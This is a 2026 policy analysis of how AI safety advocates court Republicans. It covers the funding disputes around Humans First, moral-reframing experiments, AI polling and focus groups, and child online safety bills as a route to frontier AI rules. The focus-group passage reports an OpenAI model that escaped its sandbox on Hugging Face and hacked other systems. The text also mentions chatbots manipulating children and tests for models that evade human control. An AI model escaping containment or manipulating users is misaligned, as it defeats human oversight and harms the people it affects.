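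Humans First has the most direct access to Trump's movement. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In an April article for conservatives, Kremer (2026) presented safeguards as a way for ordinary Americans to stand up to "Big AI billionaires". In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Kremer, Steinhauser and Steve Bannon, asked the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they warned in their letter of AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation.

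That request went further than many Democratic proposals, but conservative messengers don't always deliver the message AI safety advocates want. Joe Allen, who helped create Humans First, never believed that AI would ruin humanity and is more concerned about "transhumanism", the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. By summer the group was organizing protests against data centers. Blocking a data center may appeal to local voters, but it does little to make the models running in other data centers safer.

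### The charge that donors invented them

The suspicion about outside donors has some basis. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in January 2026 two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and policy work, incorporated the group that became Humans First. The center also lent it money. Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with left and right wings, then became purely conservative in April. That summer Kremer said the group had not yet repaid the loan and declined to say how large the loan was.

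The money is also linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Coefficient Giving's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, which disclosed this.

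Conservative critics concluded that donors had hired Kremer to disguise a left-wing project. Berrien wrote in *Fake MAGA?* that Humans First "poses as conservative". The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* criticized Humans First for not mentioning its effective altruist founders on its website. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, claimed that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer replied that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she had joined after hearing about chatbots that manipulated children.

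The critics are right about how Humans First started, but an organization with outside funding can still represent views that people really hold. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 protesters at one of the group's events in New Jersey. They had come because they opposed a local data center, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

The critics also have interests of their own. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, advises Innovation Council Action, which supports Trump's AI agenda. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have amplified such accusations to discourage regulation, but accepts that many AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny.

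By September, Trump administration officials were making the charge themselves. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and an undersecretary called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left. The effective altruist label therefore gives Republicans a partisan reason to distrust a warning about AI, whoever delivers it. In the invented example above, this would move a Republican messenger from the second row to the third.

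Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) quotes a sensible test proposed in 2021 by Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. Watson saw nothing inherently wrong with conservatives taking liberal money, but advised skepticism when their positions moved left as the money arrived. The Institute for Family Studies does fairly well on this test, because Toscano was criticizing the AI race months before the Future of Life Institute announced its grant. Kremer does less well, because she came to the issue through an organization that AI safety advocates had already set up. Humans First could publish the size of the loan with little downside, and this would remove one reason for suspicion.

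### Results by late 2026

Conservative groups now regularly join coalitions for strong AI rules. On September 16, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Institute for Family Studies joined progressive groups such as Public Citizen in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. A Republican senator who agreed could point to conservative support for each of these demands.

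Gage lists three Senate candidates, including Rogers, whom Alliance for a Better Future supported. All three lost, as did most Republicans backed by AI safety super PACs. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so these defeats are weak evidence of whether AI safety hurt the candidates. But they will leave the next Congress with fewer Republicans who have a record of supporting safeguards.

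On November 19, House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to develop legislation and respond to AI security incidents. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, including a co-chair, Nathaniel Moran (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). That is well short of the 31 House Republicans needed to override a veto. The Conservative Climate Caucus had dozens of members in 2025, and nearly all of them voted to cut the clean-energy credits.

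## Fitting AI risk messages to political values

The climate advertisements that shifted Republicans' views changed both the speaker and the argument, but other experiments have tested arguments on their own. If the right argument can persuade conservatives no matter who makes it, AI safety advocates have less need to find Republican champions.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. The idea comes from moral foundations theory, according to which people judge right and wrong by five kinds of concern: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. The last covers both disgust at contamination and reverence for sacred things. In surveys, liberals put more weight than conservatives on harm and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and purity.

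In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) suspected that environmentalists' arguments appealed mainly to liberals. Their research assistants rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, and found that the videos and the opinion pieces both relied on harm more than on any other moral concern.

Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 people, recruited through Craigslist, to read one of three texts. One described the destruction people cause to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. Another described how contaminated the environment had become and urged people to purify it, with pictures of a forest covered in garbage and a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read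 the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals scored about the same whichever text they read. Among readers of the purity text, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their environmental attitudes.

The same researchers tested arguments for four other policies in *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015). For universal health care, conservatives read a purity argument that uninsured people meant more infected and diseased Americans. For same-sex marriage, they read a loyalty argument that gay couples were proud and patriotic. Liberals read that military service helps disadvantaged people escape poverty, or that making English the official language would protect immigrants from discrimination. Each argument raised support among the people who usually oppose the policy.

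Few people appeal to the other side's values without help. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus for success. Only 9% appealed to a distinctively conservative value, and 34% wrote something that contradicted one. Conservatives arguing for making English the official language did no better at appealing to liberal values.

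Christopher Wolsko and colleagues found a similar effect on attitudes toward climate change, according to OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016). They presented environmental protection as a matter of patriotism, obeying authority and defending nature's purity, with pictures of flags and bald eagles. Conservatives' attitudes became more favorable, while liberals' did not noticeably change.

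The conservatives in Feinberg and Willer's results were not very conservative. The samples leaned left, and the researchers estimated effects for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the 2013 experiment, that person would score about 4.4 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is extremely conservative. Committed Republicans may be harder to persuade.

### Larger and later tests

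Later experiments have been less encouraging. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans. The messages they tested justified climate policy by its benefits for the economy, communities or health instead of by the risks of climate change. None reliably increased support, even among climate skeptics. This is only indirect evidence against moral reframing, because the messages appealed to practical benefits rather than to loyalty or purity.

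*Green and Good?* (2024) is a more direct test, a preregistered experiment in which 715 American adults read climate messages with five moral frames. Matching the frame to a person's values did not increase support for climate policy, but a mismatched frame made people rate the message as less effective. A badly chosen moral argument may therefore do worse than a plain one.

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, questioned the theory behind reframing. Conservatives care about loyalty, authority and purity, but also about harm and fairness. The researchers therefore expected loyalty, authority and purity arguments to work only on conservatives, and harm and fairness arguments to work on everyone. In 2018 they asked 375 people for their views on nine issues, then asked again a week later. The second time, some people read a short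 argument before each question. The results matched the prediction. Compared with people who read no argument, conservatives moved 8 points on a 200-point scale after loyalty, authority and purity arguments, and 9 points after harm and fairness arguments. Liberals moved 9 points after harm and fairness arguments and did not respond significantly to the others.

This helps advocates who would rather write a single message. A literature review in *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* also cites evidence that perceived harm is the best predictor of moral condemnation for both liberals and conservatives.

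The largest test is a climate "megastudy", which compared many messages in a single experiment. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a passage from a novel. One intervention, based on Wolsko's work, appealed to authority, purity and national loyalty. It was not the most effective on any outcome, and its average effects were smaller than the largest gains, which were 2.3 points out of 100 for belief in climate change and 2.6 points for policy support.

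The table puts the results on a common footing by dividing each effect by the length of the scale.

| Experiment | Argument | Compared with | Who moved | Effect as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare, 258 people | Purity | Fairness argument | Conservatives | 9.5% |
| Military spending, 306 people | Fairness | Loyalty and authority argument | Liberals | 13% |
| Same-sex marriage, 261 people | Loyalty | Unrelated text | Conservatives | 13% |
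| Official English, 278 people | Fairness | Unrelated text | Liberals | 10.5% |
| Nine issues, 375 people | Loyalty, authority and purity | No argument | Conservatives | 4% |
| Nine issues, 375 people | Harm and fairness | No argument | Both | About 4.5% |
| Climate policy megastudy, 59,440 people | Loyalty, authority and purity | Unrelated text | Everyone, on average | Under 2.6% |

The comparison is rough. Jansson and Strimling's arguments were only a few sentences long, while the 2015 ones were about 300 words. The megastudy average includes liberals, whom the moral message was not meant to persuade, and most participants already believed in climate change. But Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, divided the participants by ideology and found three interventions that raised belief and policy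 support across the political spectrum, and the moral message was not one of them.

Reframing probably does work, since Jansson and Strimling also cite a recent meta-analysis which found that matching messages to people's goals and values can change their attitudes. But the effect seems more likely to be a few points than the 10% or more found in the early experiments.

### Outside the laboratory

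Even a few points may be hard to gain in a real campaign, because voters hear several conflicting arguments, while people in an experiment usually read only one. Bernauer and McGrath point out that most people have already heard a lot about climate change, so any single new message is less likely to have an effect. They make an exception for people who know little about a subject or have weak views on it.

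That exception could apply to AI, which Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe as not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies. Advocates may therefore get more from a well-chosen argument about AI now than climate advocates could in 2016, though this advantage will shrink as voters hear more about AI from party leaders.

Another problem is that some studies excluded people who didn't pay attention. Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded 29% of the people who finished their survey, mostly because they failed attention checks or a practice task. Feinberg and Willer dropped people who spent less than 20 seconds on the health care argument. These exclusions are sensible for testing whether an argument persuades people who read it, but a campaign's audience also includes voters who don't read it.

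Effects may also fade, and most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes. Feinberg and Willer cite an exception, a 2013 study in which messages based on loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, with effects that lasted 14 weeks. That result may not carry over to AI testing, because people can recycle every week but may go months without thinking about AI testing.

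### Messages about AI

Researchers have published fewer message tests on AI than on climate. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and don't see how stories of extinction relate to their own lives.

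This doesn't mean that voters dismiss the risk of losing control of AI. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organization, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). More than 80% in each party agreed that Congress should address that risk. But people can agree with a statement in an online survey without caring enough to call a senator.

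| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% | +5 |
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it | 84% | 83% | +1 |
| Government, not companies, should lead on safety standards | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
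| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% | −11 |

The two questions on testing are the most useful for comparing messages. Republican support was 7 points lower for national-security testing than for safety testing, and Democratic support was 16 points lower. The questions described somewhat different policies, so this was not a controlled test of wording. Democrats may also have been thinking about who would run national-security tests under Trump. Still, advocates shouldn't assume that security language wins over more Republicans than safety language does.

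The most detailed evidence broken down by ideology comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious played scripts about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes the results but doesn't name a sponsor or give the scores or group sizes. The main script argued for safeguards, so the sponsor probably supported them.

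In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example made catastrophic risk plausible to people who had dismissed it as speculation.

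Some reactions differed by ideology. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Conservatives were suspicious of "more regulation" in general, but accepted specific measures such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Liberals liked these measures too, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

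A message that AI is "dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. Moral foundations theory would predict the opposite, because the message seems to appeal to sanctity, a value associated with conservatives. Perhaps liberals heard it as a complaint about how companies treat people. Advocates need to test a message on its intended audience before relying on the theory.

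Engagious found that one script could work for both sides. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face incident and then to future catastrophes, and ended with specific policies. Participants in the July groups supported those policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, so advocates may be able to win support for testing without convincing voters of that risk. But if the script stopped at current problems, a voter worried about jobs might ask for limits on layoffs, which would not prevent a model from helping to make a biological weapon.

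### One testing requirement argued three ways

Suppose a bill required frontier developers to let outside testers check, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. Advocates could defend the same bill by appealing to different values.

| Value | Argument |
|---|---|
| Harm | A model that helps someone make a deadly virus could kill millions of people who never agreed to take the risk. Companies should check for that before they release it. |
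| Loyalty and security | American companies build the most powerful AI in the world. We should make sure that terrorists and hostile governments can't turn it against our own people. |
| Sanctity | Human life is sacred. No company has the right to release a machine that could unleash a man-made plague without testing it first. |

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of each party supported mandatory testing, so there was no partisan gap to close. A gap could open if Trump campaigned against the bill. Suppose support then stood at 80% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans, and an argument added 4 points in any party that responded to it. The last column assumes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

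| Argument | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 65% |
| Harm, if only Democrats respond | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 67% |
| Harm, if both parties respond | 84% | 54% | 30 points | 69% |
| Loyalty or sanctity, if only Republicans respond | 80% | 54% | 26 points | 67% |

Harm arguments widen the party gap in support if they persuade only liberals, as the early reframing research assumed. If Jansson and Strimling are right, harm arguments leave the gap unchanged but win the most support overall, and Republicans end up just as supportive as they would after a loyalty argument. An advocate who cared only about the gap would then choose the wrong message. A message could even narrow the gap by lowering support among Democrats.

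A campaign would also probably gain less than the 4 points. If a quarter of Republicans heard the argument and half its effect lasted until the vote, Republican support would rise by only half a point (4 × ¼ × ½), compared with the 22 points lost after Trump's intervention in this example. Reframing is therefore unlikely to repair a split that party leaders have caused. It may be more useful for helping a Republican senator who already favors testing explain that position to conservative voters.

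### The objection from opportunism

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Anton Leicht warns that transparent political opportunism can hurt frontier AI policy with both parties. For example, an advocacy group might tell Democratic staff that testing will restrain Trump's allies in the technology industry, and tell Republican staff that it will help America beat China. Congressional staff talk to one another, and journalists can compare a group's advertisements. Once both sides notice, each has reason to doubt that the group believes anything it says. This would be especially damaging for AI safety groups because conservative critics already accuse them of hiding a left-wing project behind Republican messengers.

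Some people dislike tailoring their arguments even when they think it would work. Feinberg and Willer showed liberals two arguments for same-sex marriage and asked which would better persuade conservatives. Among those who picked the argument reframed for conservatives, 20% said they wouldn't use it.

One reply is that a policy can have several good justifications. Testing AI models for biological weapons risks protects both individuals and the country, so an advocate can sincerely stress whichever benefit the audience cares about more. Research that Jansson and Strimling review suggests that this need not put off the advocate's own side. When progressive candidates used the language of loyalty, authority and purity, they gained support from conservatives without losing support from liberals.

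Wolsko also cautioned against using the findings to manipulate people, and hoped for messages that include everyone's values instead of dividing the audience by ideology. Advocates could publish all their main arguments in one place and avoid using any in private that they would be embarrassed to publish. Critics could still accuse them of opportunism, but the accusation would be harder to support. It is much stronger against groups that promise each party a different result from the same bill.

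Moral arguments can also make compromise harder, even when the speaker is sincere. Feinberg and Willer cite research which found that presenting an issue as sacred makes people take more extreme positions and reject compromise. A voter who learns to see AI testing as a defense of sacred human life might object to the exemptions and delays that a bill needs to pass Congress. Sanctity arguments are therefore riskier during a negotiation than at the start of a campaign.

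### The risk of a security argument

Advocates who argue for AI safety on national security grounds may also strengthen the case for building AI faster. If the main danger is that China will overtake the United States, testing looks like a dangerous delay. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht disputes the common assumption that AI will inevitably become a national security issue. Advocates who adopt security language for short-term gain may help make it one.

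Defenders of the security argument can reply that concern for security has often meant accepting restraint. Nunn and Lugar won support for dismantling Soviet weapons by warning about proliferation, without calling for a larger American arsenal. The Engagious groups also offer some support, because most of the conservative men who worried that nothing would stop China from continuing if the United States regulated itself still favored a binding international agreement. But there were few of these men, and they may be unusual, since most Republicans in the Fox News poll preferred the United States to act alone.

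The risk depends largely on which threat advocates name. If they warn that terrorists could use an American model to make a virus, the natural response is to test the model, because building it sooner would not make it safer. Arguments about which country will have the most powerful AI lead more naturally to building faster. Advocates who need to discuss China could focus on the theft of American models, which is a reason for better security at the companies but not for skipping tests.

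## Child online safety as a route to AI regulation

Some AI safety advocates hope Congress will protect children from chatbots first and regulate frontier AI afterward, the same order as in the Engagious script. Democrats and Republicans already work together on children's online safety, and several of the politicians involved also sponsor frontier AI bills.

### Why harm to children draws both parties

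Advocates of child online safety laws can point to specific victims and their families. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Psychologists have found that people often give more to help one identified victim than many anonymous ones, though later studies suggest the effect is small. Advocates of frontier AI rules have no equivalent witnesses, because the catastrophe they want to prevent hasn't happened.

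Parents like Montoya have also become skilled lobbyists. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after being cyberbullied, has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet lawmakers, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Bereaved parents helped persuade House negotiators to drop a provision that would have overridden state laws on children's online safety. When a Senate committee voted on several bills in August 2026, parents in the room held placards showing their dead children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

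Politicians can also support the same child safety bill for different reasons, conservatives to defend parental authority and progressives to check corporate power. At that meeting, Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, said his chatbot bill would put parents in charge, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called for social media companies to take more responsibility.

### What Congress did

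The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has come closer to becoming law than any other broad bill. It would give online platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in 2024, but House leaders never held a vote, citing free speech. By August 2026, KOSA's successor had 75 cosponsors in the 100-member Senate, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

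The House wrote its own package, the KIDS Act, without a duty of care. It requires new parental controls, including for chatbots, and "reasonable policies" against certain harms. In March a committee approved it on a party-line vote, and the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, accused Republicans of "handing Big Tech a giant gift", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Pallone then negotiated a compromise that added privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. The House passed it in June by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That was 11 votes more than the two-thirds the fast-track procedure required, and at least several dozen Democrats must have voted for it.

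| Measure | Main provision | Leading supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | House 409–2; law since May 2025 |
| KOSA, Senate version | Duty of care toward minors | Marsha Blackburn (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Committee voice vote, August 2026 |
| KIDS Act | "Reasonable policies" and parental controls | Brett Guthrie (R), Frank Pallone (D) | House 267–117, June 2026 |
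| GUARD Act | Age checks for chatbots; no AI companions for minors | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Unanimous committee vote, April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and family accounts | Ted Cruz (R), Brian Schatz (D) | Committee voice vote, August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No chatbot advertising to minors; limits on chatbots' memory | Edward Markey (D) | Committee voice vote, August 2026 |

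AI companions are chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban them for minors, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill. In March the Senate also passed a bill by unanimous consent to extend children's data protections to everyone under 17 (Mollenkamp, in *Kids online safety bills move forward from Senate, House panel*).

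Even so, the Take It Down Act was the only measure in the table that had become law by the autumn. The duty of care remained the main obstacle to KOSA. Blackburn called the House version "toothless", and John Perrino, an Internet Society expert who takes no position on KOSA, told The Record that everyone was "dug in". Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

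Bills to protect children can also divide the parties. The Commerce Committee split 15 to 13 along party lines over a bill that would require pornography sites to check users' ages, on the same day that it approved four other bills by voice vote.

### App stores and state chatbot laws

States have moved faster. In 2025 Utah became the first to require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas followed a few months later. Meta supported such laws, which put most of the work on Apple and Google. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Texas law days before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. Texas appealed.

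California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind known minors that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works at a technology-policy think tank, warns of a "moral panic" and a patchwork of rules that would burden companies but do little to protect children.

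Technology companies have helped write these laws. McQue reports that Google has helped draft state chatbot rules while seeking wording that would exempt some of its main products. A state can therefore pass a popular bill that leaves out many of the chatbots children use.

### Exemptions from preemption

Concerns about child safety have repeatedly hindered attempts to override state AI laws. In 2025 Blackburn argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed laws like KOSA. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that her argument contributed to the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI regulation. When President Trump ordered action against state AI laws that December, he exempted those on child safety.

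The White House's March 2026 proposals for a national AI law again included an exemption, but its extent is unclear. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists child safety laws among those that would remain in force. Lawfare notes that the text refers to "generally applicable" laws protecting children. On a narrow reading, a state could still prosecute someone for making child sexual abuse images with AI, but it could no longer be able to enforce a law written specifically for companion chatbots. Blackburn's draft bill would keep any state law that protects minors better than the federal law does.

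In June the White House proposed that Congress block state AI laws for three years in exchange for passing KOSA, age verification and a bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Blackburn's office described a narrower deal, in which federal law would displace state AI laws only on the subjects the package covered (Biometric Update, *White House, senate revive push to block state AI laws*). The House left preemption of state AI laws out of the KIDS Act (Politico, *Kids safety package wins House approval*).

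These exemptions protect child-safety laws but could leave AI safety advocates with fewer allies. A broad ban on state AI laws threatens both chatbot rules and catastrophic-risk rules, so supporters of each have a reason to oppose it together. If the ban exempts chatbot rules, or Congress passes KOSA in exchange, child-safety groups can accept the ban and stop helping to defend catastrophic-risk rules. AI safety advocates can also appeal to child safety themselves. In June, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI cited state child-safety laws as a reason to reject preemption in the Great American AI Act, a bill about frontier developers (ArcaMax).

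### What could carry over to frontier AI

The duty of care has already spread from child online safety to AI regulation. In September, senators working on a frontier AI bill discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But House leaders dislike the duty of care more than any other part of KOSA, so they may also oppose an AI bill that includes one. The senators were already divided over how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

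Courts may also set precedents. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Treating chatbots as products that can be defectively designed could help people harmed by a frontier model. However, the company settled in January 2026, before a higher court could rule. Liability also has limits for catastrophes. A developer worth $100 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent it.

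Congress has been wary of creating new rights to sue. The Youth AI Privacy Act originally let individuals sue, but senators removed that right before approving the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

Testing and disclosure rules for children's products are less useful as a precedent. A company can comply with a chatbot law by checking ages, adding a crisis hotline or switching off a feature for teenagers. None of these steps requires the company to find out whether the underlying model can help make a biological weapon, or to examine a model it uses only internally. A child-safety law could still provide a regulator with staff who understand AI companies, which would help if Congress later widened the regulator's duties.

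### Do the same politicians support both?

The main frontier proposals have not had comparable votes, so the best test is to see who leads them.

| Politician | Child-safety work | Frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | KOSA, GUARD Act | Federal program to assess and monitor AI |
| Josh Hawley (R) | GUARD Act | The same program, with Blumenthal |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | Take It Down Act | Catastrophic-risk testing plan, with John Thune |
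| Adam Schiff (D) | CHATBOT Act, SAFE KIDS Act | MONITOR Act |
| Maria Cantwell (D) | Supports KOSA | Framework on catastrophic AI risks |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | KOSA | Draft bill with a federal program to test advanced AI |
| Erin Houchin (R) | Leads House Republicans' work on children's online safety | Cosponsored the July FRONTIER Act |
| Ted Cruz (R) | Take It Down Act, CHATBOT Act | Led the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws |
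| John Curtis (R) | CHATBOT Act, SAFE KIDS Act | Leads none of the main proposals |
| Brett Guthrie (R) | KIDS Act | Leads none of the main proposals |

The overlap is substantial, especially among Democrats. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes Cantwell's framework, released in October. Houchin was one of three Republicans on the FRONTIER Act in July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

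But cooperation on children doesn't reliably lead to cooperation on frontier AI. Schiff and Curtis introduced a chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, together in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026), but Schiff's MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor. Hawley and Blumenthal work together on both subjects, but they proposed licensing advanced AI models in 2023, two years before their chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, so their partnership on chatbots can't have caused their interest in frontier AI.

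Cruz is the most important exception. He chaired the committee that approved most of the children's bills and sponsored two of the measures in the first table, yet he wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Houchin also treats child safety and AI regulation differently. She told The Daily Signal that states should be free to exceed federal rules on children's safety, but the July FRONTIER Act she cosponsored set uniform national standards.

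No frontier AI requirement appears to have passed either chamber of Congress as part of a child-safety package. Blackburn's March draft came closest to combining the two. It included KOSA, the GUARD Act, and an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for severe risks, along with preemption and rules against "woke" AI. A Utah bill would have required developers to publish plans for both public safety and child protection. Despite the child-protection provisions, the Trump administration wrote to the Republican leader of the state's Senate to oppose the bill.

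Advocates outside government have combined the causes more successfully. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, which campaign on children's safety online, signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding frontier standards. Their signatures give a senator who trusts them on children a reason to listen to them on catastrophic risk. The ARI letter mentions chatbot protections for children as worthwhile but leaves them out of its minimum demands.

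### Speech, privacy and LGBTQ content

Civil liberties groups think many of these bills would restrict lawful speech. David Inserra of the Cato Institute said KOSA would let the government define protected content as dangerous to minors. Critics also fear that platforms would remove useful information, such as advice on healthy eating, to avoid liability for promoting eating disorders. KOSA's supporters reply that it targets design features like endless scrolling. A platform can change these features without deleting anything, but the content they show a child is often part of the harm.

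The privacy objection is harder to answer. The KIDS Act does not explicitly require age verification, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that platforms facing liability for minors will have to work out which users are minors. That could mean collecting driver's licenses or face scans from adults as well as minors.

Fear of how officials would use the law has also divided Democrats. In a 2023 interview that also covered KOSA, Blackburn named protecting children from transgender influence as a conservative priority, though her office said she was discussing separate issues. Several LGBTQ organizations dropped their opposition in 2024, after the sponsors barred state attorneys general from enforcing the duty of care. The worry returned with the Trump administration. After the August vote, Markey said KOSA could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young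 people" and accused Trump's Federal Trade Commission of targeting transgender children (Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026)).

A frontier testing law avoids much of this because it needs no information about users' ages and can name specific dangerous abilities rather than a category as broad as "harm to minors". That is a good reason to recruit the child-safety coalition's sponsors but keep frontier rules in a separate bill.

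### Could a child-safety law use up the demand for regulation?

A senator who has voted for a chatbot law can tell worried voters that Congress has acted on AI, even though the law does nothing about catastrophic risk. Frontier bills also need the same committees and must-pass legislation as children's bills, and Congress has little time for either. It had only a few working weeks between its August recess and the midterms, and children's bills were competing with government funding for that time. For this reason, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin had tried in June to attach child-safety measures to the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

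There is little sign so far that child safety and broader AI regulation displace each other. California enacted its companion chatbot law within weeks of a law on frontier developers, and Cantwell released her catastrophic-risk framework two months after helping to advance KOSA. Public demand for AI regulation also rose in 2026, after the Take It Down Act had become law. But Congress hasn't passed a major children's bill, so these cases can't show what would happen if it did.

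The next Congress may provide that test. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and the House Republican leaders who blocked the duty of care will lose control of the floor. Trump may still want something in return for his signature, since the White House was willing to accept KOSA in June only as part of a deal to override state AI laws.

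## AI laws in Republican-led states

While Congress argued over children's bills, Republicans in several states wrote AI laws. These laws show which kinds of regulation conservatives will vote for when their party is in charge. Most deal with fake voices and images, disclosure, or the government's own use of AI, and very few address catastrophic risk.

### What the main laws require

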